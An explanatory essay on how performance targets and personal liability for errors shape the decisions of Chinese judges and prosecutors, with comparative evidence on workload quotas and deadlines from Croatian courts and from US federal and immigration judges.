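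The court had 387 overdue cases to clear and a target of closing 90% of them by 31 May. Ten days before the deadline, judges had closed 342, and the newsletter told them they needed seven more. They closed another 25, leaving 20. Several of those involved defendants from Taiwan or Korea, and others were waiting for an audit or a public notice to a missing defendant. An earlier newsletter had told judges to be especially careful with cases about Taiwanese investment, but the time index did not account for that care.

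Ng and Chan have no data on how the judges closed those 367 cases. In other fieldwork, they saw judges visit stubborn litigants repeatedly, ask officials elsewhere for favours, and pay extra compensation from court funds. Some people who had waited more than a year for an answer must have welcomed the drive. But laziness was not the main cause of the delays. Court J's managers examined 200 randomly chosen overdue cases and found good reasons and correct paperwork in about 47%, reasons but incomplete paperwork in another 47%, and a poor excuse in only about 6%.

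### How courts raised their scores

The oldest trick was for courts to refuse new cases late in the year. Courts traditionally reported a clearance rate, the number of cases closed divided by the number received. A court that receives 1,000 cases in a year and closes 900 has a clearance rate of 90%. If it turns away 60 cases in November and December that it could not have finished by New Year, the rate rises to 900/940, or about 96%, without any judge doing more work, and 60 people have to wait to sue. In many parts of China, litigants found it hard to file a case after October.

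The Supreme People's Court tried to remove this incentive by measuring the share of cases closed within the legal time limit, normally six months. A case filed in November would not be late until the following May, so a court could accept it without hurting that year's figures. But judges could lawfully pause the time limit while they waited for something outside their control. A personal injury case that took seven months, two of them spent waiting for a medical report, counted as five. Some judges paused it without good reason, to hide idleness or to put off a ruling that was bound to be appealed. Court J's managers complained of forms that cited mediation several times when the case file had no record of it.

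The new index therefore ignored these pauses and counted the seven-month case as overdue. Judges could no longer improve their figures by pausing a case on a weak excuse, but a judge who waited for necessary evidence now looked as slow as one who had done nothing. Judges resented this index more than almost any other.

Court J's managers also explained how to gain points from disputes the parties had already settled. When people settle privately, the plaintiff usually withdraws the case, and the court records a withdrawal. If the judge instead writes up the agreement as a court mediation, the case counts as a mediation. In Court J's province, the mediation rate had a weight of 12% and the withdrawal rate 5%, so a newsletter urged judges to do their best to close settled cases as mediations. If each index moved point for point with its rate, relabelling ten cases in every hundred would add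 1.2 points for mediation and subtract 0.5 for withdrawal, a net gain of 0.7 points without any more disputes being settled.

Some courts raised their score on the mediation rate by moving cases between procedures. A single judge hears simple cases under a simplified procedure, and a panel hears complicated ones under the standard procedure. Mediations under the standard procedure counted for more. These courts started most cases under the simplified procedure and moved a case to the standard one when it was about to settle, even though it no longer needed a panel by then. Cases that would not settle stayed under the simplified procedure, where they lowered the score less.

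| Practice | Effect on the records | Effect on the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing late filings | Higher clearance rate | A delay before they can sue |
| Stopping the clock without good reason | Fewer overdue cases, where pauses count | A longer wait that the figures hide |
| Relabelling private settlements | More mediations, fewer withdrawals | Little, since they had already agreed |
| Moving cases that are about to settle | Higher mediation rate for standard cases | A difficult case may stay with one judge |

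Only the relabelling changed little beyond the records. The other practices changed when people got a hearing or who heard them, although none required a judge to decide a case wrongly.

### Pressure to settle

Scoring probably changed the outcome of disputes most by pushing judges towards mediation. Parties cannot appeal a mediated settlement, so it could never become one of the reversals that counted heavily in the fairness score. A settlement also closed the case, often sooner than a judgment would, and raised the mediation rate. In the national version of the system, that rate counted for 8% of its group, or 2.4% of the overall score. Judges probably gained more from avoiding reversals than from raising their mediation rate.

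Individual judges had a further reason to avoid writing judgments. *An Uphill Battle* describes a commission in each court that examined reversed judgments and deducted points for lesser faults, such as misinterpreting the law. Even a reversal that was not the judge's fault stayed on the record and made promotion less likely. An intermediate-court judge quoted in the article said that heavy caseloads forced judges to work "factory style", and that no judge would take a personal risk to do justice.

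The article gives an example from the enforcement of judgments, where courts also had targets for speed and completion. A claimant wins two million yuan, but the defendant refuses to pay. The court encourages the two sides to negotiate, and the claimant, afraid of getting nothing, accepts one million. The court can then report the case as finished. A defendant who understands the targets has a reason to delay, because the court will press the claimant to take less.

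Researchers saw similar behaviour in other courts. *Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (2018), by Li, Kocken and van Rooij, draws on long fieldwork at a court in central China. That court sought the largest increase in its mediation rate with the least burden and risk to itself. This undermined the purpose of the central government's incentives and drew scarce staff into unnecessary mediation, some of it far from any courtroom. Han, a law lecturer who observed two basic-level courts and then worked on secondment at a third, said mediation was so dominant that it shaped even the judgments judges did write. He warned that this might cause a crisis in court mediation.

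Han finished his fieldwork in January 2011, before the CQAS became a national system, so the CQAS cannot have been the only cause of what he saw. Wang Shengjun, who led the Supreme People's Court from 2008 to 2013, promoted mediation as a way to preserve social harmony, and judges would have felt pressure to mediate even without an index. A settlement can also serve the parties better than a judgment that the loser will not obey. The targets made it harder for judges to distinguish those cases from ones in which a claimant needed a ruling.

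None of this work counts wrong judgments, so it can't show how many people lost cases they should have won. Reversal rates aren't a reliable measure either, because judges could lower them by mediating, or by asking the higher court how to decide a case before ruling on it, a practice called *qingshi*. Ng and Chan studied one court, which they chose partly because it was an extreme case. The newsletters they studied were written by the court's managers, so they are good evidence of what the managers wanted but much weaker evidence of what judges did in a particular case. Peter Chan also wrote *An Uphill Battle*, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Together with the fieldwork elsewhere, they are strong evidence that scoring distorted court records and reasonable evidence that it changed how some disputes ended.

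### Targets after 2014

The Supreme People's Court announced the end of the rankings on 27 December 2014. *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators*, a post on the lawyer Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor, summarises the decision. Statutory time limits would remain targets, and the other indicators would become reference data for analysing the courts' work. The court also opposed refusing cases at year-end. The decision followed the court's own fieldwork and complaints from lower courts, legislators, lawyers and academics. He Fan, a judge on the court's research staff, welcomed the change but pointed out that some local leaders were still pressing judges to work overtime to close cases.

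Judges Ng and Chan later interviewed saw little difference. Courts had gone back to the clearance rate, which a judge in Beijing called just another set of numbers with the same purpose. Superiors still pushed judges to close overdue cases, and in many courts a reminder flashed on the judge's screen when a case passed its time limit.

Some courts tied pay to output more directly than before. The Shandong High People's Court's 2018 provisional rules for assessing its own judges, *法官审判业绩考评实施细则（试行）*, made the number of cases a judge handled the main measure, weighted by type and difficulty. Quality, speed and practical effect also counted. The benchmark for 2019 was six closed cases a month, or five in February. Each quarter, the court added up all its judges' points, calculated how much bonus money each point was worth, and paid judges accordingly. If the bonus fund is fixed, a judge with 60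 of the court's 3,000 points receives 2% of it, and less if colleagues close more cases.

In November 2021, the Supreme People's Court issued new guidance on evaluating judges, which addressed one weakness of the CQAS, its use of the same measures for courts with different jobs. According to China Justice Observer's *SPC Improves Performance Evaluation of Judges* (2021), indicators for basic-level courts should emphasise establishing the facts and resolving the dispute in substance. Indicators for intermediate courts should emphasise settling disputes accurately at the final instance, and those for high courts should emphasise correcting legal errors and making rulings consistent. These aims are closer to what people want from a court than a count of closed cases, but they are harder to measure.

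The court revised its indicators again in 2023. In the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s Top Keywords in 2023 and Their Impact in 2024* (2024), Finder recounts that when she mentioned the revision to a well-known scholar of Chinese courts, he replied with a link to Goodhart's law. Also in 2023, the court introduced a system in which senior judges review other judges' decisions. Fan (2024), a law professor in Shanghai, argues that court leaders also use supervision to divide their court's performance targets among its judges and link the results to personnel decisions. A judge may therefore feel pressure to meet an indicator after talking with a superior, even if nobody publishes a ranking.

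Chinese courts were still using indicators in late 2025. The Supreme People's Court reported in *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) that, among the indicators with set benchmarks, five had exceeded expectations and seven were within a reasonable range. A fixed range puts less pressure on courts than a league table, because every court can meet it at once and a court already inside it has less reason to push further. The Supreme People's Court also warned against concluding cases superficially or in a rush, but it took falling rates of appeal, reversal and remand as proof that first-instance judgments had improved. The judgments may have improved, but these rates also fall when judges avoid decisions that somebody could appeal.

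By 2026, the targets covered more than trials. Finder, in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026), quotes an experienced judge who said that courts had performance indicators for the suggestions and advice they give to outside bodies. The same article describes a single digital platform that lets the courts supervise each case from start to finish. According to the work report it analyses, artificial intelligence may only assist, and judges alone are responsible for their decisions.

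### Prosecutors withdraw their indicators

China's prosecutors later went through a similar cycle and gave a clearer explanation for ending it. *How to Evaluate Prosecutors?* (Chan and Wu, 2024) explains that department leaders had for decades assessed prosecutors mainly on the number of cases they handled. In 2020, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, introduced 87 indicators of case quality. The indicators would allow comparisons between regions, departments and individuals, according to Xinhua's *China's supreme procuratorate issues new assessment criteria for case handling* (2020).

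The office cut its indicators from 46 in March 2023 to 38 in January 2024, partly so that prosecutors would not be trapped by data, according to its notice *SPP streamlines case quality evaluation indicators for procuratorial organs* (2024). In October 2024 it stopped using the indicator system and the rankings. Liu (2024) reported for Xinhua that it did so because some offices and prosecutors had put their effort into attractive figures and high rankings instead of good casework, and it considered inappropriate assessment an important cause.

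The office kept collecting data, but managers now use the figures only to pick out cases that deserve a closer look. A reviewer then reads each file and decides whether there was a mistake. Gao and Zhang (2025), who work for the prosecution service in Xinjiang, describe an office that compared decisions to prosecute or drop environmental cases across different areas. In the first quarter of 2025, it flagged 17 unusual cases for review, corrected the original decisions where the review found them wrong, and held the people responsible to account. Reviewers still need time and independence to judge cases well, and the penalties give prosecutors a reason to avoid unusual decisions that might attract a review.

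Padding continued after the rankings ended. Gao and Zhang report that analysts in Xinjiang noticed cases that seemed to exist only to raise the case count. A check across the region then found more of them in some basic-level offices, along with clusters of near-identical cases. Old habits may explain this, or local managers may have kept informal targets. Gao and Zhang recommend turning the quantity, quality and effect of casework into measurable indicators, and punishing people who falsify the data.

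New forms of assessment followed in 2026. In January, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (SPP) announced regulations on inspecting and reviewing case quality, described in *SPP issues guidelines for case quality inspection and review* (2026). *SPP* (2026), its April notice on prosecutors' performance in court, mentions key indicators and scoring criteria for an evaluation by visiting teams. *SPP Procuratorial Committee reviews case-handling quality and efficiency* (2026) shows that when SPP leaders met in July to analyse the first half of the year, they still looked at national rates of refused arrests and dropped prosecutions.

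## What does personal liability for errors do to judges?

Chinese courts were punishing judges for individual mistakes before the CQAS began, and they still do. Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, described the rules in *Judicial Disciplinary Systems for Incorrectly Decided Cases* (2009). By the 2000s, local courts included "incorrectly decided cases" in their annual performance targets. The rules went well beyond corruption and gross negligence. A judge could be penalised when a higher court overturned a ruling, even if the judge had acted in good faith and the appeal judges had only interpreted the law differently. Minzner traced the idea back to imperial China, where officials also faced punishment for wrong judgments.

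### Asking the appeal court first

These rules encouraged qingshi, or consulting a higher court before ruling. A trial judge who fears a reversal can call a judge at the court that would hear the appeal, describe the dispute and ask how to rule. If the trial judge follows the advice, the higher court would have to contradict itself to overturn the ruling.

An appeal is useful because the losing side gets a second judgment from people who had no part in the first. Suppose a trial court decides 100 difficult cases and gets 20 wrong. Every losing party appeals. The appeal judges read the files, hear both sides, correct 15 of the 20 errors and leave the sound rulings alone, so five wrong judgments remain. Now suppose the trial judges ask the appeal court first and follow its answers. The appeal judges work from a short summary, get 15 cases wrong, and stand by their answers when the appeals arrive.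 The trial court now gets 85 cases right instead of 80, and its reversal rate falls from 15% to zero, but 15 wrong judgments remain after appeal instead of five.

The numbers are invented, but any court that counts reversals would record the change as a success. The parties may also never learn of the conversation, so they can't correct whatever the trial judge left out of the summary. A rater who copies a senior checker's grade creates the same false confirmation.

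### How Court T reviews its judges

Reforms that began in 2014 gave Chinese judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their rulings. Ng and Chan, who studied the newsletters of Court J, later obtained internal documents that show how this rule is applied at Court T, their name for a basic-level court in the suburbs of a major city. They read 169 review reports from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed a vice-president, a division head and three frontline judges. They also asked judges at 15 other courts how reviews worked there.

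Court G, the intermediate court above Court T, had changed or sent back most of the reviewed cases. Court G first says whether it thinks the trial judge made a mistake. Court T then asks three or four of its own judges to study the file and write a report, and invites the trial judge to respond. Most trial judges don't respond, and those who do always dispute the assessment. A committee led by a vice-president considers the report, and the court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges, makes the final decision. The court circulates the results internally every quarter. The parties don't hear about the review, and it can't change the judgment in their case.

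In one case, Judge Zhang ordered a couple to pay a builder about one million yuan. The couple said they had paid someone else for repairs, but they had no invoices. On appeal, Court G's Judge Sun accepted that they had spent about 500,000 yuan, without explaining the figure, and halved the award. Court G then told Court T that Zhang had made a mistake. Zhang told his reviewers that Sun had mentioned how strongly the couple objected to the ruling. Court T's committee decided that Zhang had followed the law and that Sun's reduction lacked a firm legal basis, so Zhang lost no points. The builder's award remained halved.

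A review ends in one of five findings. A flaw is a breach of procedure or of the court's internal rules that doesn't make the outcome wrong. An error is a serious breach of procedure or a clear mistake of fact or law that harms someone. Ng and Chan report that judges in many urban courts earn one point for every 100 cases they close without a reversal or a retrial order, which gives a sense of how large the penalty for each finding is.

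| Finding | Points lost | Trouble-free cases needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Flaw | 0.1 | 10 |
| Major flaw | 0.5 to 1 | 50 to 100 |
| Minor error | 2 | 200 |
| Major error | More than 2 | More than 200 |

A judge who closes 300 cases a year needs eight months of trouble-free work to make up for one minor error. Losing points reduces the judge's year-end bonus and chance of promotion. If a judge deliberately broke the law, the court can also begin disciplinary proceedings.

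This scoring rewards caution more than speed. A judge gains a hundredth of a point for closing one more case but loses two points for a minor error. If consulting a higher court takes as long as closing one more case, it raises the judge's expected score whenever it lowers the chance of a minor-error finding by more than half a percentage point. Unequal blame for errors also pushes the judge towards whichever ruling is safer on appeal.

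### A wrong character and two million yuan

Judge Deng wrote 丛 instead of 从 in a plaintiff's name. The two characters look alike and sound the same. The reviewers pointed out that the correct name was on the plaintiff's identity card and on the form appointing his lawyer, both in the file. They recorded a major flaw, although this was Deng's first such mistake. Under the court's scale, a major flaw cancels the credit for 50 to 100 cases.

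In a more serious case, Judge Fu ruled that a defendant didn't have to repay a two-million-yuan penalty that the plaintiff had paid to a third party. The intermediate court reversed the decision and said Fu had misunderstood the legal nature of the payment. Fu told the reviewers that he had sought the high court's approval before ruling, spoken to an intermediate court, and then gone back to the high court, which confirmed that the facts were clear. The reviewers attributed the reversal to "different interpretations" and found neither an error nor a flaw.

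The report on Fu's case does not say these conversations protected him from blame, and the law may have been open to two readings. But Ng and Chan think the committee accepted informal consultation as part of the system. If so, consulting others protected Fu even though it did not prevent the reversal. An AI system that recommends a ruling could protect judges in a similar way, especially where they must explain in writing why they depart from its advice.

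The two cases also differ in how easy the mistake is to prove. Anyone can check a name against an identity card, but competent judges can disagree about a contract. A reviewer with little time will therefore find it easier to penalise small slips than bad reasoning. Court T's reviewers worked from the file alone, on top of their normal caseloads.

Their standards also varied. In an inheritance case, Judge Dai awarded a dead man's village property to the sister who had cared for him, and the appeal court gave it to his brothers. Court T cleared Dai and complained that the higher court had put too much emphasis on legal effects, although other reports stressed following the law closely. In a dispute over a loan of more than 23 million yuan, the committee admitted that the higher court had applied the law correctly, but recommended against recording an error because courts across the city were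 inconsistent on the point. Yet it criticised other judges for departing from the higher courts' standards. A judge who read these reports would know that penalties were possible but not how to avoid them.

### Sparing colleagues and pleasing seniors

The reviewers often know the judges they review and have worked on cases with them. Ng and Chan found that reviewers were reluctant to cost a colleague a bonus, an attitude they sum up as "today it's you, tomorrow it's me". A harsh reviewer may be under review themselves the next quarter.

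The figures fit this account. Court G found mistakes in more than 60% of the 169 cases, or at least 102. Court T's final decision was "not wrong" in 95 cases, and it found a flaw or an error in the other 74. Since Court T always agreed when Court G found no mistake, it must have cleared the judge in at least 28 of the cases where Court G had found one, more than a quarter of them. Court T rejected only one of Court G's 11 adverse assessments in 2020, but about 40% of 29 in 2021.

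Another possible explanation, besides loyalty among colleagues, is that Court G had an interest in finding fault because it was assessing people whose rulings it had just overturned. Trial courts can rarely request a review of the appeal court's mistakes. Court T also didn't protect everyone, since it recorded 13 errors in 2022 after recording none in 2021. An outside panel would have to reread the files to show whether Court T was too lenient or Court G too harsh.

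The second effect is that ambitious judges have a reason to stay on good terms with the senior judges who decide whether they erred. The old rules let a superior change a ruling before the judge issued it. Under the new rules, the adjudication committee can protect a judge afterwards by declaring a reversed decision "not wrong". Many frontline judges believe that the committee is more lenient with colleagues who respond eagerly to their leaders' policies than with others who make the same mistake.

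This goes further than Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which workers guess what the boss thinks of the task, because Court T's judges also have to care what the boss thinks of them. Ng and Chan's evidence for favouritism is that judges believe it happens. They don't compare the penalties popular and unpopular judges receive for the same mistake. But the belief is enough to make a judge hesitate before annoying a vice-president.

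The judges at the 15 other courts described regular reviews at all three levels below the Supreme People's Court. Some high courts in major cities have review teams of more than 50 people. Some basic-level courts deduct money directly from the bonus instead of counting points. Ng and Chan found these judges through personal contacts, and most were in cities, so the survey shows that reviews are widespread but can't show how harsh they usually are.

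### Typos, assistants and old cases

Xin He's *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi* draws on interviews with 17 judges and three former judges from different regions and levels of court. The rules hold judges responsible for corruption, for mistakes of fact or law, and for flaws in procedure or paperwork that have "serious consequences", if the judge acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Nobody has defined "serious" precisely. People have complained about judges interrupting them, recording their statements inaccurately and making typos, and every complaint must get an official reply.

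Judges are also liable for mistakes by their support staff. Under the reforms, each judge was supposed to have an assistant and a clerk for jobs such as drafting judgments and transcribing hearings. Most of the judges Xin He interviewed said this hadn't happened. Some shared an assistant with another judge, and others had assistants they couldn't rely on. Many assistants were recent graduates, often without a law degree, who saw the job as a step to something else.

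The reforms also cut the number of judges from 210,000 to 120,000. The average judge handled 152 cases in 2017, about three times as many as in 2008, and ordinary judges in basic-level courts commonly had more than 300. A judge who handles 300 cases a year and makes a mistake in 1% of them will have made 60 mistakes after 20 years. A petition, an inspection or an unrelated investigation could expose any of them. One judge told Ng and Chan that judges were being asked to carry too much risk, and mentioned Ma Ruizhi. Prosecutors charged Ma with abuse of power in 2013 after she mediated a routine loan dispute in which the parties had hidden evidence to harm a third person. She was eventually cleared.

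Some court staff responded to liability by avoiding the work. When courts selected the smaller group of judges, some older staff preferred to become assistants or move to departments that don't hear cases. Others, especially women in their forties, chose pretrial mediation or the division for simple cases. Heavy workloads and modest pay rises also put people off, so liability can't explain all of these choices. These moves take some of a court's most experienced people off the cases that most need experience.

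Liability also gave senior judges a reason to take back some control. A vice-president of an intermediate court told Xin He that the share of decisions changed or sent back had risen from under 10% to 20% after judges gained more power. She partly blamed the new freedom and began to require a briefing whenever the judges on a panel disagreed. She signed nothing, but the judges had followed all her suggestions. A judge who disagrees with two colleagues therefore brings all three to her attention, and can avoid that by keeping quiet.

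### What liability replaced

The best argument for liability is the problems with the system that came before it. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Shall Undergo Review and Approval Before Rendering Judgments* (2018) explains that judges needed approval for their rulings from superiors who hadn't tried the case. This was meant to help inexperienced judges, but it also let superiors and local officials pressure them. If a ruling was wrong, the judge who drafted it and the superior who signed it could blame each other.

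The reforms let judges sign most of their own rulings, under the slogan "let the adjudicator judge, but hold those who adjudicate accountable". According to official estimates quoted by Ng and Chan, judges and panels now sign more than 98% of cases without further supervision. The judges Xin He interviewed said improper interference had clearly declined. In one case, a senior member of a court approached a judge about a lawsuit involving his son's law firm. She refused to help, and he arranged a complaint against her. The court eventually removed him from his post, but it also criticised her for failing to record his approach.

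Another case shows how liability and deadlines can support a judge against a powerful official. A company had received cement worth 700,000 yuan and refused to pay. The local Communist Party official in charge of legal affairs summoned the judge and the court president and made it clear that he favoured the company. The judge and the president tried to arrange a settlement, then delayed in the hope that the official would change jobs. But the court enforced its deadlines strictly, so the judge eventually had to rule, and ordered the company to pay. A neighbouring court gave in to the same official in a related case. When the official came under investigation a year later, that court received a reprimand.

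Liability was also a response to a real problem of wrongful convictions. In 2021, courts acquitted 116 wrongly convicted people on retrial, according to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report. By 2025, the number had fallen to 39. The court attributes the improvement to reforms that put more weight on evidence tested at trial. Lifelong liability may have helped by making judges more careful, but it also gives courts a reason not to reopen old cases, since each acquittal exposes whoever convicted the defendant to liability. Either effect could have contributed to the fall in acquittals.

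Court leaders still review some cases before judgment, however. According to the same report, they "read and checked" 14.2 million cases in 2025, when courts concluded 36.2 million. Official accounts deny that this restores the old approval system. A leader who has doubts about a case can send it back to the panel or refer it to a group of senior judges, but isn't supposed to dictate the result. A judge with lifelong responsibility for the ruling may still find it hard to ignore a leader's doubts, and may be glad that someone else has read the draft.

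The cement case and Fu's case involve different kinds of mistake. Punishing a judge for bending the law to please an official discourages conduct that the judge knows is wrong. But a judge who honestly disagrees with a higher court about a contract can avoid the penalty only by predicting or finding out what that court thinks. The rules reflect this difference by reserving the worst penalties for deliberate violations, but Court T's reports show how hard it is for reviewers to tell an honest disagreement from an error.

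### Reviewing every prosecutor's cases

China's prosecutors are also accountable for life, as China Daily's *China's top procuratorate releases documents to enhance judicial accountability* reports. In February 2025, four months after dropping its indicators, the national prosecution office issued trial rules for reviewing individual cases. The rules combine checks by the people who handled a case, for which the prosecutor in charge is primarily responsible, with a separate evaluation (Li, 2025).

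The final rules, which took effect on 1 February 2026, grade cases as excellent, qualified, basically qualified or unqualified. The Supreme People's Procuratorate also requires offices at every level to analyse the reviews' findings and use them to improve later work. In May, it trained more than 100 staff responsible for these evaluations. The head of its case management office hoped that review would become a routine part of handling every case, according to the procuratorate's *Training session held to enhance case quality evaluation at procuratorates nationwide* (2026).

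Reviewing every case removes one of the distortions at Court T, where a judge could usually escape review by avoiding a reversal. The top grade also lets reviewers recognise good work, which a scale from "not wrong" to "major error" does not. But a prosecutor who reports a mistake during the first check may create evidence for a later penalty. The more the result affects pay or promotion, the stronger the temptation to report no mistakes.

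Local offices already use reviews in different ways. In Xixiang county, Shaanxi province, prosecutors check their own cases, their departments check them again, and the case management office evaluates them. Legal Daily (2026) reports that this process found and corrected 35 problems, and that the office reinforces it through performance assessment and training. In Luozhuang district, Shandong province, the office keeps what staff call an "error notebook", a list of problems from past reviews. Its head of case management told Procuratorate Daily (2026) that checking the notebook while working on a case had helped prosecutors avoid many of these problems.

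## Do quotas lower the quality of decisions in other courts?

Nobody has counted how many cases Chinese judges decided wrongly because of their targets. Researchers in Croatia and the United States have come closer to such a count, because courts there record when judges rule and whether the losing side appeals. Most of this research compares judges' decisions under more pressure with those under less.

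### Croatia's month-end rush

Croatia has given its judges numerical workload targets since the early 2000s. Chen and Nagarathinam describe the rules in *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*. Each year the Ministry of Justice gives every type of case a point value and sets the number of points a judge must earn that year. For a civil judge in a municipal court, the target equals about 165 standard cases. Court presidents check each judge's progress every month. A judge who falls behind gets a written warning, and one who repeatedly fails to reach 80% of the target can lose the job. Judges who beat the target improve their chances of promotion.

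Chen and Nagarathinam examined about 4.1 million civil and commercial cases that courts decided between 2010 and 2016. On the second-to-last day of a typical month, courts closed about 60% more cases than on an average day, and on the last day they closed about twice as many. The pattern appeared every year and at every level of court in the data. Judges also left less time between the final hearing and the decision as the end of the month approached.

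Losing parties appealed rulings from the last ten days of the month about 9% more often than earlier ones. They appealed only about 4.3% of rulings overall, so the increase is about four appeals per 1,000 rulings. The rush itself is much shorter than ten days, so the effect on the final day could be larger or smaller.

The rush happens even though Croatia also scores judges on how many of their rulings survive appeal. That score covers several years, so one bad ruling barely changes it, and a reversal may come long after the monthly check the judge was trying to pass.

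Chen and Nagarathinam mention similar targets in other places, including Malaysia, where the backlog fell by about half in two years under quotas set for whole courts. They also describe China's CQAS as still in force, although it ended in 2014.

### Appeals, errors and profits

An appeal doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake, since a party may appeal a correct ruling because it is short and poorly explained. Chen and Nagarathinam don't report how often higher courts overturned the late rulings. They are still collecting measures from the text of published judgments, such as length and citations, which could show whether judges reason less thoroughly at the end of the month.

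Judges also choose which cases to close late in the month. Parties rarely have reason to appeal a settlement, so if judges finish more contested judgments at the end of the month, appeals will rise even if errors don't. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that this choice should work against their result, because a judge who needs to raise a count will close easy cases, which attract fewer appeals. But Croatian judges collect points, and a routine enforcement case earns only a fraction of what a contested trial does. A judge who is short of points may gain more by finishing a difficult judgment that needs one last revision.

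The shorter gap between hearing and decision is better evidence of haste, but it doesn't show which cases the judges hurried. The main appeal estimates adjust for the month, weekday, week and year, which would remove the effect of a busy December, for example, but not the effect of a difference in the type of case. The paper reports that the result also holds in comparisons of decisions by the same judge and in cases where both sides had lawyers, but it doesn't give those figures. It also gives the sample as 4.07 million cases in one place and 4.18 million in another.

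Chen and Nagarathinam matched the cases to company accounts and found that defendant firms with late-month rulings later had profits about a third lower than firms with earlier rulings. In the main estimate, profits rose by about 49% at firms with earlier rulings and hardly changed at firms with late ones.

Hasty rulings seem unlikely to make so large a difference. There were only about four extra appeals for every 1,000 late rulings, so even if each extra appeal wiped out a firm's whole profit, average profit would fall by about 0.4%. Most of the damage would have to come from bad rulings that nobody appealed. But some hasty mistakes should help the defendant, unless haste tends to favour plaintiffs, and the authors don't report who won.

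Their measure of profit may also exaggerate the effect. They used the logarithm of profit plus one, which magnifies small changes near zero. A firm that goes from no profit to 1,000 euros counts as a change of 6.9, while one that goes from 100,000 to 110,000 euros counts as about 0.1. A modest number of firms moving in or out of profit could therefore shift the average substantially. The formula is also undefined for losses of one euro or more, and a firm that loses a case may well make a loss. Profits in the two groups followed similar paths before the rulings, which is reassuring, but the result on appeals is more trustworthy than the result on profits.

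### A public list of late judges

Federal district judges in the United States face milder pressure. Twice a year, the courts publish the name of every judge with motions pending for more than six months or civil cases more than three years old. A judge on this "six-month list" risks only embarrassment, because federal judges hold office for life and the Constitution protects their salaries.

The list still changes what judges do. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of motions for summary judgment, which are one side's requests for the judge to decide the case without a trial. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before the courts compiled the list. The average motion took 10 to 30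 days less than it otherwise would have, but some motions with distant deadlines took longer, perhaps because judges put them aside for urgent ones.

De Figueiredo and colleagues called their evidence that judges made more errors only suggestive, but they still concluded that the list did more harm than good and recommended abolishing it. In *Take Down the List*, a review of an earlier version of the study, Thomas (2018) agreed that Congress should abolish the list.

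Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, better isolated the effect of the deadline by comparing motions filed days apart. A motion filed at the end of February can appear on the list at the end of September, about seven months later. One filed in early March can't appear until the following March, about 13 months after filing. The two motions should otherwise be much alike. Judges decided the motions with the nearer deadline about 14% faster, a little over three weeks on an average of 5.4 months.

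Higher courts also overturned more of these faster rulings. In most of the estimates in the appendix to Petkun's *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (October 2025 draft), rulings with the more distant deadline were three to five percentage points more likely to survive an appeal. The same test on made-up cut-off dates, a month or two from the real ones, showed no such difference.

This is stronger evidence of error than Croatia's appeal rate, because another court examined the rulings and found fault with them. It also shows why appeal rates can mislead. People appealed about the same share of rulings on either side of the cut-off, so a researcher who looked only at appeals would have concluded that the deadline did no harm.

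The result has weak points too. When Petkun used only motions filed within a week of the cut-off, where the two groups should be most alike, the difference in reversals disappeared. That comparison has too few cases to rule out a difference of up to about four points. Prisoners' rights cases were also slightly less common among motions with the distant deadline. Petkun's 2020 thesis, *Essays on the law and economics of public institutions*, contains an earlier version of the research. It used nearly 500,000 motions and reported only mixed evidence of an effect on quality.

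Judges saved little time by making these errors. Petkun estimated that the list saved about 4% of the total time judges took over these motions, and the appendix shows that the margin of error often includes no saving. Nearly all of the saving came from motions with the nearest deadlines, and later delays in the same cases cancelled out part of it.

Measuring courts doesn't always lower the quality of their decisions. *Information Provision and Court Performance* describes an experiment that gave courts feedback on their own work. The courts decided motions and scheduled hearings more promptly, with no loss of quality. The simplest feedback worked best, while comparisons with other courts sometimes caused minor friction. The feedback seems to have helped mainly by making useful information easier for court managers to find, which puts much less pressure on an individual judge than a public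 list of names does.

### Seven hundred cases a year

US immigration judges, who decide whether the government may deport people, have far less protection than federal district judges. They work for the Justice Department, in its Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR). In March 2018, EOIR announced new requirements for a satisfactory performance rating, starting that October. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges on how many cases they close and how fast they hear cases*, a judge had to complete at least 700 cases a year, meet at least three of six time limits, and have fewer than 15% of their decisions sent back by the appeal board.

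Blasingame and co-authors found, in the American Political Science Review, that judges ordered more people removed from the country after the quota began, although nothing in these targets favoured deportation. They followed 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before the quota and the year after. They matched each later decision with earlier ones by the same judge in the same city, in cases with the same recorded features, such as the person's nationality and whether they had a lawyer.

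| Outcome | Year before | Year after | Increase in comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings ending in a removal order because the person was absent | 13.4% | 18.3% | About 1 point |
| Decisions on the merits ending in a removal order | 30.7% | 38.8% | 2.2 points |

The yearly percentages for decisions on the merits cover only people who weren't in detention, while the 2.2 points cover everyone. Even so, the increases in comparable cases are much smaller than the raw ones, which suggests that the mix of cases also changed. The smaller figures still imply about 5,000 extra orders against absent people in the first year, and nearly 7,000 on the merits.

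A target for speed favours removal because removal is usually quicker. When someone misses a hearing, the judge can order them deported in minutes, and they can't appeal directly. To grant asylum, a judge normally has to hold a full hearing, which may come years after the case begins. The 15% limit also favoured removal, because judges could expect the appeal board, most of whose members the Trump administration had chosen, to be harder on grants of asylum than on removal orders.

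Time pressure can't easily explain the whole effect, however. Judges registered as Democrats became 3.6 points more likely to order removal on the merits, while Republican judges showed no clear change, although both groups had to complete 700 cases. If judges had issued the extra removal orders only to save time, Republicans should have issued more too, unless their rate was already too high to rise much. Some judges may have treated the quota as a message about what their employer wanted. One former immigration judge said, "You know the boss wants removal orders, not grants." Workers in Prendergast's model similarly report what they think the boss believes.

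Hausman, Ho and colleagues (2022) studied the same courts in *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication* but chose not to estimate the quota's effect, because they saw no credible way to isolate it. A government shutdown stopped almost all hearings for people outside detention from late December 2018 to late January 2019. Arrests of Central Americans at the southern border roughly quadrupled between the 2018 and 2019 fiscal years, and the pandemic disrupted the courts in 2020.

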